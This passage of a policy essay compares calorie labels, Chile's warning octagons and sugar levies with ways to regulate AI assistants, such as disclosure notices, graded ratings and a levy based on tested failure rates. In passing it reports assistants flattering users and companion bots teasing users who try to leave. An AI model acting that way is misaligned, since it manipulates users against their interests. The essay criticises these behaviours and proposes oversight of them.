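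The English survey's result fits the Cochrane result better than it seems. The average purchase in England was about 1,000 calories, so a 1.8 percent cut would be 18 calories, which is too small for the survey to detect. The survey also had no comparison group, and its first round took place soon after pandemic restrictions ended, when people may have been eating out differently.

Most customers in the survey said they either had not noticed the labels or had not used them. After the rule, 32 percent said they had noticed calorie information, up from 17 percent, but only about a fifth of those who noticed it said they had used it. Across the whole sample, the share using labels rose from 2 to 6 percent. If each of those extra customers had ordered something 200 calories lighter, the average purchase would have fallen by only 8 calories. The labels did help customers estimate how many calories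 they had bought, but few acted on the information. Customers with more education were more likely to notice and use the labels.

Menu labels might still work by embarrassing restaurants into serving lower-calorie food. *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* tested this by comparing the online menus of 78 large chains in September 2021 and September 2022. Hughes reports in *Has mandatory calorie labelling worked?* that the average item had 9 fewer calories, a 2 percent drop, mostly because chains removed high-calorie dishes and added slightly lower-calorie ones. There was little sign that they changed recipes. Calories fell 11 percent in burgers but rose 16 percent in sandwiches, and the share of items over 600 calories rose from 21.8 to 22.2 percent.

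Hughes points out that the chains had little commercial reason to do more. The rule has no calorie threshold below which a chain faces fewer requirements. A chain that cuts a burger from 900 calories to 850 still has to list the calories, and nothing else about how it can sell the burger changes.

### Chile's law

Since June 2016, Chile's Food Labelling and Advertising Law has required any packaged product that exceeds its limit for sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories to carry a black octagon on the front saying "high in" that item. A product that exceeds all four limits carries four octagons. Earlier front-of-pack labels were mostly voluntary, such as the Keyhole logo for healthier foods in Scandinavia and traffic-light labels in Britain. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, count more than 25 countries that have since approved or considered warnings like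 Chile's.

Besides requiring the octagon on products that exceed a limit, the law bars companies from marketing them to children under 14 and schools from selling them, promoting them or giving them away. It covers only products with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat, so plain oats carry no octagon even though they exceeded the first calorie limit.

The government announced three sets of limits at the start and phased them in over three years so that companies had time to change their recipes. The table shows the limits for solid food, per 100 grams.

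| | Phase 1 (2016) | Phase 2 (2018) | Phase 3 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 350 | 300 | 275 |
| Sugar | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Saturated fat | 6 g | 5 g | 4 g |
| Sodium | 800 mg | 500 mg | 400 mg |

Phase 2 also banned television advertising of labeled products between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., whoever was watching.

### What Chileans bought

The fullest evaluation is *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, an interrupted time series analysis of packaged food and drink purchases by 2,842 urban households from July 2013 to June 2019. To keep the definition constant, "labeled products" here are those over the phase 3 limits, whether or not they carried an octagon at the time.

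| Change from expected trend | Labeled products, phase 1 | Labeled products, phase 2 | All purchases, phase 1 | All purchases, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | −17.1% | −23.0% | −8.8% | −8.3% |
| Sugar | −26.7% | −36.8% | −17.6% | −20.2% |
| Sodium | −15.2% | −21.9% | −11.6% | −13.8% |
| Saturated fat | −10.9% | −15.7% | −8.6% | −9.6% |

In phase 2, people bought 52 fewer calories a day from labeled products and 15 more from unlabeled ones, a net reduction of about 36. Two thirds of that reduction came from drinks. Calories from solid food fell by only 4 percent, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. Poorer and richer households cut their total calories by similar amounts, unlike in England, where the labels mainly reached better-educated customers.

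The figures for labeled products make the law look more effective than it was, partly because shoppers bought other things instead and partly because manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label. Suppose a family buys the same yogurt every week, and the maker cuts its sugar from 12 grams per 100 grams to 9, just under the final limit. The family's recorded purchases of labeled yogurt drop to zero, even though its habits haven't changed and its sugar from yogurt has fallen by only a quarter. The figures for all purchases avoid this problem, so they are the ones to quote.

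Even these estimates depend on method. *Changes in food purchases after the Chilean policies on food labelling* (Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues, 2021), an earlier evaluation of phase 1, found that calories purchased fell by 23.8 percent for labeled products but by only 3.5 percent overall, less than half the later estimate. The earlier study used the looser phase 1 limits to classify products as labeled, which affects the split between labeled and unlabeled products but not the total. The choice of baseline probably matters more for the total. Taillie and colleagues based the expected trend on 18 months of purchases before the law, while the later study used three years. When the later study tried an 18-month baseline, its estimated effect on food calories shrank or reversed, but the effect on drinks remained. Together, the studies suggest that phase 1 cut total calories purchased by somewhere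 between 3 and 9 percent, with the strongest evidence for drinks.

Neither study covered fresh produce, loose bread or meals bought outside the home, and neither measured anyone's weight. Researchers could not properly repeat the studies for phase 3 because mass protests in late 2019 and then the pandemic disrupted shopping.

### How much of this was the label

The household data can't be used to separate the effects of labels, marketing rules and school rules, so any split between them would be a guess. The same limits trigger all three parts of the law. A chocolate milk over the sugar limit had to carry the octagonal warning label, and at the same time it could no longer be advertised to children or sold in school kiosks. The law applied nationwide, so no region had the labels without the other rules. In phase 2, the tighter limits took effect together with the daytime advertising ban.

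Packages with octagons reached the shelves gradually, many weeks before the legal deadline, which provided some evidence about the effect of the label alone. In *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior*, Araya, Elberg and colleagues (2018) studied purchases at one large retailer as labeled packages replaced unlabeled ones. Demand for labeled cereals fell, but according to Barahona and colleagues, the same study found no such effect for chocolates or cookies. This is good evidence that the octagon reduces demand by itself, but only in the very short run and only for some foods.

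Cereals and chocolate differ in what shoppers already know. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) combined sales data from Walmart's Chilean stores with a survey of 1,500 people in Argentina, who had not seen the labels at home. The survey asked them to guess the sugar and calories in each cereal. When cereals that people wrongly thought were low in both received an octagon, demand for them fell 40 percent relative to unlabeled cereals, and the drop lasted. Demand for cereals that everyone knew were sugary fell only slightly and temporarily.

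The 2025 study by Barahona and colleagues extends this to other foods. Sales of labeled cereals fell by 26 percent relative to unlabeled ones, but the drop was only 10 percent for soft drinks, whose sugar content people guessed accurately. Shoppers also switched within categories, swapping one cereal for another rather than cookies for fruit. Labels therefore have the most effect where people are mistaken about a product and can easily switch to a similar one without a label. The labels gave shoppers almost no help in choosing within categories where nearly all products or almost none were labeled, and these categories made up 59 percent of spending.

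### Recipes that changed to avoid the label

Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, photographed packages in Santiago supermarkets before the law and after each of its three phases. Among the best-selling products, the share over at least one phase 3 limit fell from 70.8 percent before the law to 63.4 percent after phase 1, 54.5 percent after phase 2 and 52.5 percent after phase 3. The share fell most among drinks and other liquids, from 52 to 26 percent.

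Companies reformulated their products about as far as the limits required. The median breakfast cereal had 22 grams of sugar per 100 grams before the law and 9.5 grams after phase 3, when the limit was 10. Median sodium in the same cereals rose from 183 to 275 milligrams, still well under the limit. When a product is subject to several limits, a company can make up for the taste lost by cutting one ingredient by adding more of another that is still below its limit.

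How much companies reformulated also depended on the cost. Barahona and colleagues found that makers reformulated virtually all yogurts over the limits, usually by replacing sugar with sweeteners, but only 5 percent of labeled cookies. Sugar gives cookies their bulk, and they may crumble without it. Many sweets were also far above the limit. A quarter of sweet baked products had more than 37 grams of sugar per 100 grams, and a maker that cut this to 25 would still have had to display the octagon.

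Rebolledo and colleagues can't rule out that some of the change came from new products replacing old ones rather than from new recipes, or from causes other than the law. They also can't tell whether the labels, the marketing limits or the school ban influenced companies most. But sugar levels clustering just under a legal limit are hard to explain without the law. Recipe changes also help people who never look at a label. Barahona and colleagues modeled the cereal market and estimate that recipe changes made the law's benefit to consumers 70 percent larger than if only shoppers had responded.

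### What twelve states require chatbots to disclose

Chile's octagonal food warning label could work by giving shoppers new information, giving companies a reason to change their products, and identifying products that other rules restricted. American states have so far relied mainly on a different kind of notice for companion chatbots.

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help.

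The laws differ on almost everything else. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, so they could apply to general-purpose assistants. Some states require one notice at the start, while others require repeated notices in long conversations. Washington requires providers to stop the chatbot from telling any user that it is human, while several other states require this only for minors. All the laws except New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors, which generally include measures against emotional manipulation and rewards meant to keep them engaged.

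New York's law, the first of the group, requires the chatbot to state that it is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243 requires a reminder at the same interval for users the provider knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break. For adults, SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person might otherwise think they were talking to a human.

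### Whether "I am not human" helps

The experience with cereals and soft drinks suggests that notices telling users they are talking to an AI will do little for most of them. Someone who has downloaded an app called an AI companion, picked its personality and paid for a subscription already knows that it is an AI, just as someone buying a cola already knows what its octagonal warning label says. The notice corrects a mistake only when the user believes the AI is a person, which might happen if the user is a young child or a very confused adult, or if the bot insists it is a person.

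Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, add that many disclosure laws exempt cases where it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, but it may remove the notice from the apps where people become attached. They also argue that knowing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't protect people. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, attributed feelings to it even though they knew it was a program, and current AI companions encourage this far more effectively. Similarly, in the *Science* experiments on sycophancy, telling people that an AI had written a flattering reply did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

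The notice could even backfire. Frei and Sparzynski cite research suggesting that people who know they are talking to a machine may trust it more and tell it more, especially if they are socially anxious. Some studies found that chatbots seemed more relatable and less unsettling when they were open about being artificial. This is plausible, since some of the people Data & Society interviewed had turned to chatbots because they feared that humans would judge them, and to such a person "I am not human" is a reason to keep talking. But Frei and Sparzynski's article is an opinion piece that summarizes other work and reports no trial of the notices that states now require. Legislators therefore have good reason to test their wording on real users before making it compulsory, but not enough evidence to abolish the notices.

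More specific wording might work better. A North Carolina bill, SB 624, would have companions tell users that they are statistical models built to mimic conversation, and that they don't feel love or have preferences of their own. Many more people could be mistaken about that than about whether the app is human, so by the logic of the cereal study this disclosure is more likely to change behavior. But it would also contradict what a relationship-seeking companion says in the rest of the conversation, and a user who reads that the companion feels nothing, then that it missed her, may well believe the second statement.

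Few people will see timed reminders, which also limits their effect. Participants in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged only a few minutes a day, whereas a three-hour timer is aimed at a small group of very heavy users. That group may be the right one to worry about, but the timer can miss some of them too. Someone who opens the app for ten minutes twenty times a day spends over three hours on it, yet may never have a conversation long enough to trigger the reminder. A limit based on total daily use would include that person.

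Frei and Sparzynski suggest showing reminders only in emotional or intimate conversations. This would reach more of the relevant users and spare someone who is debugging code all afternoon. But the reminders would interrupt people when they are upset, and a badly worded one could feel like a rejection.

A reminder to take a break is more useful than a reminder that the chatbot is not human, because a person absorbed in a conversation can lose track of time. But the companion chatbot can still reply after the reminder appears, and De Freitas and colleagues found that a teasing reply to a goodbye can keep people talking. If a law requires break reminders but doesn't restrict such replies, the app can show the reminder and then persuade the user to stay. The law should also forbid chatbots from discouraging people who try to leave.

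The notices also give providers no reason to improve their assistants. A Chilean yogurt maker could remove the octagonal warning label by cutting sugar, but a chatbot provider has to show the same notice whether its assistant gives honest advice or flatters everyone. In this respect, "you are talking to an AI" is weaker even than a calorie count, which varies with the food.

### A public rating of assistants

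A regulator could instead test how assistants behave and publish a grade for each, on the app store page and wherever people sign up or renew. This would tell users something they can't easily find out. A person who asks about a quarrel with her sister sees only the answer to her own side of the story, and can't tell that the assistant would have supported her sister just as warmly. Pulipaka and colleagues' test of longer conversations showed that assistants do differ. Many are also close substitutes, which was the other condition for labels to change what Chileans bought.

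Those results also show why grades may suit assistants better than a single warning. If the regulator required a warning above a 20 percent failure rate, all eight models in that test would carry it, so it wouldn't help users choose between them. If the threshold were 70 percent, none would carry it. The regulator could instead use five grades, with A for failure rates below 15 percent, another grade for each further 15 points, and E for anything over 60. Grok 4.6 at 26 percent and GPT-6-Astra at 27 percent would both get a B, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 64 percent would get an E. Its maker could then earn a D by reaching 55 percent and a C by reaching 40, whereas a cookie maker in Chile got no credit for going halfway to the threshold.

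Grades have boundaries too, and companies will cluster just inside them. A failure rate can shift by a few points when the test is repeated, so a model at 58 percent could get a D one week and an E the next. The regulator would need larger samples near a boundary, and grades wide enough that different letters reflect a real difference in failure rates. It would also have to tie each grade to a particular version of the product and withdraw the grade when the provider changes the model.

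Users may not respond strongly to a poor grade, because some of them want what it warns about. Just over half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison chose the sycophantic AI. A poor grade might put off those who want objective advice, but others could read "often takes your side" as a recommendation. Barahona and colleagues make a similar point about food labels, which correct false beliefs but do less for people who know what they are buying and lack the self-control to stop. Dependent AI users fit that last description fairly well.

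A rating could have a larger effect on companies. Schools, employers and health services choose assistants for many people at once, and their purchasing officers have no reason to prefer one that flatters. Journalists would also report the rankings, but embarrassment alone did little to change English restaurant menus. Providers would probably take a rating seriously only if these buyers used it.

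Providers could often improve a bad grade with little effort. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, better instructions alone would have raised Gemini 3.8 Flash from an E to a B without making it less warm. Sycophancy in a general-purpose assistant therefore seems relatively easy to reduce, like the sugar in yogurt rather than the sugar in cookies. Relationship-seeking in a companion app may be harder to reduce, because the simulated relationship is much of what customers pay for. Makers of these apps might accept a bad grade and leave their products unchanged, as the makers of Chilean sweets did.

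Grading only one behavior could repeat the problem of the saltier cereals, since a provider can make an assistant less sycophantic by making it colder. Separate grades for taking the user's side, discouraging people from leaving and responding to distress would reveal such changes. More than a handful of grades would be hard to read on a phone, and Chile uses only four warning labels for nutrients and calories. Announcing stricter grade boundaries in advance, as Chile did with its limits, would also give companies a reason to keep improving after they reach the first target.

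A rating can also determine which other rules apply to a product, as the octagon did for schools and advertising. Connecticut's law already forbids offering minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model is capable of them if a user pushes hard enough, so a company can't easily tell whether it complies. If the law relied on a published test with a stated pass mark, the company could check before launch, much as a Chilean yogurt maker could read the sugar limit and know that 9 grams was low enough.

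## Taxes and prices

A tax can reduce the harm a product does by raising its price so that people buy less, or by charging companies more for the harmful version so that they change it. Governments have mostly designed drink taxes for the first purpose. *Understanding sugar-sweetened beverage tax implementation globally* (Moreno Loaeza, Lara-Castor and colleagues) counts 64 countries that introduced taxes on sugary drinks between 1990 and 2024. Of these taxes, 45 percent depend on the drink's price, 44 percent on its volume, and only 5 percent on its sugar content. Only this last kind, which charges more for the more harmful product, could work on an AI assistant.

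### Taxes that raise the price

*Outcomes Following Taxation of Sugar-Sweetened Beverages* (Andreyeva, Marple and colleagues, 2022), a review for the World Health Organization that pooled 62 studies, provides the main evidence on prices. On average, shop prices rose by 82 percent of the tax, and sales of taxed drinks fell by 15 percent. The review estimates the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in sales divided by the percentage change in price, at −1.59. A tax worth 10 percent of the price would therefore raise the price by 8.2 percent and cut sales by about 13 percent.

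Results varied widely around these averages. The review's ranges for a future tax run from 9 to 156 percent for pass-through and from a 38 percent fall to an 8 percent rise for sales. A government that adopts a tax from abroad therefore can't count on the same effect.

The review estimated that people drank 18 percent less, but the margin of error just included zero, so the change was not statistically significant. Only nine studies contributed to the estimate, and the reviewers rated most studies of consumption as low quality. The sales figures are much more reliable, though they can't show who drank less.

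Mexico and Philadelphia are the two most studied cases. Mexico introduced a tax of one peso per liter in January 2014, about 10 percent of the price. Colchero and colleagues (BMJ, 2016) found that purchases of taxed drinks over the first year were 6 percent below the expected trend, and 12 percent below it by December. Purchases of untaxed drinks, mainly bottled water, rose.

Philadelphia's tax, which began in January 2017, was much higher at 1.5 cents per ounce. Roberto and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2019 that sales of taxed drinks at chain stores in the city fell by 51 percent. But shops just outside the city limits sold more of these drinks, which offset about a quarter of the drop and made the net fall 38 percent. Counting only sales inside the city would have overstated the effect by a third. The tax also covered diet drinks, so companies could not avoid it by replacing sugar with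 sweetener.

Besides crossing a boundary, shoppers can avoid a higher price by switching to a cheaper brand. Alvarado, Adams and colleagues (2023) describe this in *A systematic scoping review evaluating sugar-sweetened beverage taxation from a systems perspective*, along with manufacturers who launch cheaper brands for these shoppers. Shoppers who switch brands drink as much sugar as before and may pay no more for it.

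### Denmark's fat tax

In October 2011, Denmark introduced the world's first tax on saturated fat. The tax was 16 kroner, a little over €2, per kilogram of saturated fat in foods containing more than 2.3 percent, such as butter, cheese, meat and cooking oil. Smed and colleagues estimated in the European Journal of Clinical Nutrition in 2016 that the tax reduced saturated fat intake by about 4 percent.

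Denmark repealed its fat tax after 15 months. The government said the tax had raised food prices, burdened companies with paperwork, put jobs at risk and led Danes to shop across the border. It also dropped plans for a wider tax on sugar. The tax failed politically, although it had roughly the effect that could be expected from a modest price rise.

The choice of foods to tax probably made this outcome more likely. Butter is mostly fat, so a dairy couldn't change the recipe and still sell butter. The tax could only make ordinary groceries more expensive, which voters noticed every week, while any benefit to their heart health was years away.

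Denmark then abolished its much older tax on soft drinks in 2014, again partly because of cross-border shopping. *Shaping Soft Drinks* (Di Novi and Salari, 2026) cites a Danish government estimate that purchases across the border made up about 23 percent of soft drink sales in 2013. Sales of regular cola in bars and restaurants rose by about a liter per person, or 16 percent, in the first year after the repeal. But newly launched drinks did not become more sugary. Perhaps customers had grown used to less sugar. If so, a tax that changes recipes may have effects that continue after it is repealed.

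### The UK's Soft Drinks Industry Levy

The UK designed its levy on sugary drinks to change their recipes. The government announced it on March 16, 2016, and began collecting it on April 6, 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay it at a rate that rises in steps with the drink's sugar content.

| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per liter, April 2018 | Levy per liter, since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 g | 0 | 0 |
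| 5 g to under 8 g | 18p | 20.8p |
| 8 g or more | 24p | 27.8p |

The UK government's *Check if your drink is liable for the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* lists the current rates. Pure fruit juice, drinks that are at least 75 percent milk, and companies that sell less than a million liters a year were exempt from the start.

*Does a Spoonful of Sugar Levy Help the Calories Go Down?* (Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp, 2023) explains why this design worked on companies. The levy was large enough that, with sales tax, it could add 57.6p to a two-liter bottle that often sold for £1. Companies could also avoid all of it by cutting sugar to a technically feasible level, usually about half the original amount, and they had two years to do so.

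The threshold also helped rivals coordinate. A lemonade maker that halves its sugar risks losing customers to a sweeter lemonade. If the tax rose smoothly with every gram, the company would have to guess how much sugar its competitors would cut. The 5-gram threshold gave every company the same obvious target, and the levy was large enough that competitors would probably aim for it too.

Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, tracked the drinks on supermarket websites. They found that by February 2019 the share with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml, the threshold for the UK soft drinks levy, had fallen by 33.8 percentage points, from about 52 to 18 percent. Fruit juices and milk drinks, which were exempt, changed little, so the levy is the likely cause. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*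 found that the share of drinks below the threshold was still rising slowly in March 2020.

Among major brands, only full-sugar Coca-Cola, full-sugar Pepsi, Red Bull and Monster kept their recipes and paid the levy. Dickson and colleagues found that these drinks' prices rose by more than the levy and that their sales volumes fell by about 20 percent. Scarborough and colleagues estimated that companies passed on only 31 percent of the levy to consumers in the top tier. The two studies measured prices differently. Scarborough's team used prices listed on supermarket websites and gave slow-selling and popular drinks equal weight, whereas Dickson's team used the prices customers actually paid, including in corner shops.

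Dickson and colleagues estimate that the levy cut intake by 6,600 calories per person per year, or 18 a day. More than 80 percent of that reduction came from new recipes, mostly introduced before the levy took effect. Brands that changed their recipe generally neither changed their prices nor lost sales. One of the three authors works for the drinks company AG Barr, which supplied the data. A drinks company might welcome the finding that most of the reduction came from manufacturers, but the supermarket data also show large recipe changes.

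The levy's total effect is less certain. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* (Rogers, Pell and colleagues, 2023) compared purchases a year after the levy began with the trend before its announcement. Households bought 2.6 percent more soft drinks by volume, but the total sugar in them was 2.7 percent lower, a reduction of 8 grams per household per week. They didn't buy more sweets or alcohol. This paper replaces one that the BMJ retracted after the researchers found a mistake in how they had weighted the data.

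Eight grams is far less than Dickson's estimate of 18 calories a day per person, which is 4.5 grams of sugar, or about 75 grams a week for a household of average size. Rogers and colleagues left out drinks that people bought and consumed away from home, which explains some of the gap. Their treatment of the existing trend probably explains more. In their data, the sugar that households bought in soft drinks fell from 364 grams a week before the announcement to 307 in the levy's first year. But purchases of sugary drinks were already falling, and Rogers and colleagues assume that they would have kept falling at the same pace. If the decline would have slowed without the levy, their method underestimates the levy's effect. Both studies found that sugar fell without people buying fewer drinks, which was the levy's aim.

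### What the levy left undone

A tiered levy gives companies no reason to cut sugar beyond the next threshold. *Soft Drinks Bottling Line*, a March 2026 report from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British economics research group, shows that drinks bunched just below the 5-gram threshold. Drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar made up 2 percent of the market by volume before the levy and 8 percent in 2023. A cola with 10.6 grams is taxed at the same rate as one with 8, so its maker would save nothing by cutting to 8.5. The lower tier is nearly empty, and about 97 percent of what companies owe comes from the higher tier, according to the UK tax authority's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy statistics commentary 2026* (HMRC, 2026).

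Inflation also weakened the levy because the government left the rates unchanged for seven years. By early 2025, the 24p rate was worth 18.7p in 2018 money. The government is now raising the rates each April.

The UK government announced in *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) that the levy's threshold will fall to 4.5 grams in January 2028, when milk drinks and plant-based substitutes with added sugar will also lose their exemption. A draft law, set out in the government's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy changes*, would put both measures into effect. The government had proposed 4 grams, but producers replied that many drinks already had as little sugar as was technically possible, and that ministers were unfairly changing the target. Industry sources told The Grocer, a trade magazine, that 4.5 grams was much easier to accept because the UK's nutrient profile model already uses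 that threshold for drinks.

The IFS expects the changes to cut intake by only 0.3 calories per person per day. Part of the reason is that a small recipe change can reduce sugar intake less than a price rise caused by the levy. If a drink goes from 4.9 to 4.4 grams of sugar per 100 ml, its buyers consume half a gram less per 100 ml and see no change in price. If the maker instead paid the levy and raised the price, some buyers would switch to a sugar-free diet version. The changes also leave the sugariest drinks relatively cheaper than before. *Changes to UK soft drinks tax are a missed opportunity*, a BMJ Group article, criticizes the government for dropping a proposed higher rate for drinks with 10 grams or more.

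Companies that reformulated to just under 5 grams must now pay to do it again. The IFS argues that initially setting the threshold at 4.5 grams might have achieved more, and that firms may hesitate to invest if they expect it to keep changing. The government has promised to make no further changes before the next election. Publishing a schedule of every step at the start, as Chile did, would have avoided much of this trouble.

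### Comparing flat and progressive taxes

In a University of York working paper, Di Novi and Salari compare taxes in Belgium, France, Hungary, Ireland, Portugal and the UK. For each country, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of untaxed countries that matched its sales or sugar levels before the tax, and measured how far the country's actual figures then diverged from it. They conclude that progressive taxes, whose rates rise with sugar content, reduced sales more reliably than flat ones.

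That conclusion is plausible, but the results are mixed. After Portugal introduced a two-tier tax, shop sales of regular cola fell by around 2 liters per person per year. In the UK, they fell by 5.7 percent in the levy's first year. But Ireland's tax, which closely resembles the UK's, had no detectable effect on sales. In France, sales had already dropped below the control in 2017, the year before the country replaced its flat tax with a progressive one.

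Tax design doesn't consistently predict reformulation either. Average sugar in new and relaunched drinks fell in the UK, in Ireland and in France after it reformed its tax, as expected. But it also fell by about 2.3 grams per 100 ml in Belgium, which had a flat tax that covered sweeteners as well as sugar. Belgian companies couldn't lower their tax by changing their recipes, so something other than the tax rate must explain much of that fall. Portugal's tiered tax produced no significant reformulation.

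Di Novi and Salari measured sales of regular cola, but the big colas were not reformulated in Britain, so a study of cola will miss most of what the UK levy achieved. The British evidence for tiered taxes is strong because it tracks individual products as their sugar content falls to just below a tax threshold. The six-country comparison adds only modest support.

### Who pays

The usual objection to these taxes is that they are regressive. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food and drink, so a tax that raises prices costs them proportionally more. IFS adds that a tax can't target only the people who drink too much. Someone who knows the risks and enjoys an occasional cola also pays the tax and gets nothing in return.

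Defenders of the taxes reply that poorer people gain the most in health, because they suffer more from diet-related disease and respond more to prices. Mexico's results fit this argument, since the poorest households cut their purchases by 9 percent in the first year, more than other groups. But Di Novi and Salari cite studies that found weaker effects among disadvantaged people and habitual drinkers. If heavy users keep buying as much as before, the tax takes their money without improving their health.

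Another reply is that governments could spend the revenue on the people who pay the tax. That would work, but only 13 percent of countries with such taxes reserve the money for public health.

The best way to make a sugar tax less regressive is to design it so that few people pay it. When a lemonade maker halves the sugar and keeps the price, a poor family drinks less sugar at no extra cost. Dickson and colleagues point out that this makes the UK levy much less regressive, though it also leaves less revenue to redistribute. HMRC collected £327 million from the levy in 2024–25, about £5 per person. Changing the recipe also takes away the old taste, which some people would rather have paid to keep.

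### What a government could tax in an assistant

A tax on subscriptions would do little to reduce use, because an extra message usually costs the user nothing. A 10 percent tax on a $20 subscription adds $2 a month however much the person chats. A few people might cancel, but many of them would move to the free version, and the most attached users would probably be the last to cancel.

Taxing the provider for each minute of use would be more direct, and it would give the company a reason not to prolong conversations. But time spent is a poor measure of harm. Someone who debugs code for three hours would generate far more tax than someone who gets a flattering answer about a quarrel in thirty seconds. The simplest way for a provider to reduce its tax would be to limit free use, which would hurt people who can't afford a subscription. A tax per user has the same drawback. In October 2025, Chicago's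 mayor proposed taxing social media companies 50 cents a month for each user in the city beyond the first 100,000, to help pay for mental health services.

Advertising revenue is a better target because it is one of the rewards for keeping people talking. Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra message earns the provider 1 cent from ads and costs 0.8 cents in computing, for a profit of 0.2 cents. A 30 percent tax on ad revenue would leave the provider with 0.7 cents, so the extra message would lose money. A tax on profit would take only part of the 0.2 cents, so the provider would still gain from prolonging the conversation.

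Economists have proposed such taxes for social media. In 2019, Paul Romer argued in the New York Times for a progressive tax on revenue from targeted digital ads, to push companies toward subscriptions. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a 50 percent tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. Maryland passed a much smaller tax on digital advertising in 2021, with rates from 2.5 to 10 percent depending on the company's size.

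Pushing AI companies toward subscriptions solves only part of the problem, because users who are attached to an assistant also renew their subscriptions. An advertising tax would apply at the same rate to ads on honest and flattering assistants.

The best-known proposal to tax AI services themselves came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May 2025, he suggested to the news site Axios that governments might take about 3 percent of the revenue from AI use and redistribute it, because he expected AI to displace many workers. None of these proposals ties the tax rate to how a product treats its users.

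Under a levy modeled on Britain's soft drinks levy, the regulator would test each assistant, for example by counting how often it sides with users who are in the wrong, and charge the provider according to the result. Users would not need to see a price. The provider would pay for each of its users in the country, including those who use the assistant for free, just as a drinks company pays for each liter.

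### A provider's decision

In an invented example, a provider has 10 million users in a country and earns $20 a year from each, or $200 million. Its assistant fails 60 percent of the regulator's test conversations. The government announces an annual levy of $2 per user for assistants that fail more than 50 percent of the conversations and $1.50 for those that fail between 30 and 50 percent. Providers whose assistants fail less than 30 percent pay nothing. The provider expects to lose some users as its assistant becomes less flattering.

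| Choice | Failure rate | Users | Revenue | Levy | Revenue after levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 60% | 10.0 million | $200.0m | $20.0m | $180.0m |
| Improve a little | 45% | 9.8 million | $196.0m | $14.7m | $181.3m |
| Get just under the line | 29% | 9.5 million | $190.0m | $0 | $190.0m |
| Go much further | 15% | 9.1 million | $182.0m | $0 | $182.0m |

Without the levy, the company would change nothing and keep $200 million. With it, the best choice is to get just under the line and stop there, like a lemonade maker at 4.9 grams. In general, a provider in the top tier does better by going under the line than by paying if

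$$\text{levy per user} > \text{share of users lost} \times \text{revenue per user}$$

Here the right-hand side is 5 percent of $20, or $1, so a levy of $2 is enough. For a companion app that would lose a quarter of its users, the right-hand side is $5, so the company would pay the $2 levy and carry on as before, as Coca-Cola did.

The share of users lost also depends on what competitors do. Suppose the company would lose 5 percent of its users if every company changed, but 12 percent if it changed alone, because some would leave for a more flattering rival. Changing alone would leave it with $176 million, less than the $180 million it keeps by paying the levy, so it will change only if it expects its rivals to change too. A clear threshold and a single start date make that expectation more reasonable, as they did for drinks. With a levy of $2.50, the company would do better to change even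 if its rivals did not, because paying the levy would leave it with only $175 million.

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of users would leave if an assistant became less sycophantic. It is unlikely to be zero, because some people prefer sycophancy. But the Gemini model that became much less sycophantic with better instructions stayed just as warm, which suggests that a general-purpose assistant could improve without losing many users. Providers routinely run experiments on retention, and a government should ask for the results before it sets the rate, because a levy that is too low will raise money without changing how companies design their assistants.

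### Where the drinks model needs changing

A levy gives companies a stronger reason to train for the test than a poor grade on a label does. In the example above, $20 million a year depends on the result. A government should therefore publish scores for a year or two before it bases a levy on them, to find out how easily companies can game the test.

Sharp steps are also riskier when scores shift between runs, because a provider at 29 percent could score above 30 by chance and owe more than $14 million. A sliding rate would reduce this risk. At 7 cents per user for each percentage point above 30, an assistant at 60 percent would pay $2.10 per user and one at 31 percent would pay 7 cents. The companion app that can't afford to get below 30 percent would still save 70 cents per user by improving from 60 to 50. IFS prefers a tax that rises continuously with sugar for similar reasons. Keeping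 the zero rate below 30 percent would still give competitors a common target.

Two years' notice would be too long for a product that companies can retrain in weeks. Six months might be enough if the test already exists. The thresholds would have to tighten more often than the UK's, which will have stood for almost ten years by 2028, so the law should set out the later thresholds from the start.

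Users can switch to a foreign provider more easily than Philadelphia shoppers can leave the city to avoid its drinks tax. The levy should therefore depend on where the user is, and foreign providers should have to pay it too. People who run a downloaded model on their own computer would avoid the levy, but there are probably few of them. An exemption for small providers, like the UK's for small drinks companies, would spare start-ups a cost they can't afford. The exemption should not cover companion apps aimed at children, because even a small company can do serious harm there.

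A levy that works also raises little money. The UK government had forecast £520 million for the first year but received £240 million, because manufacturers had already cut the sugar in so many drinks to below the taxed level. In the example above, the provider ends up paying nothing. The regulator would still have to test its assistant every few months, so a separate fee on every large provider, whatever its score, should fund the testing.

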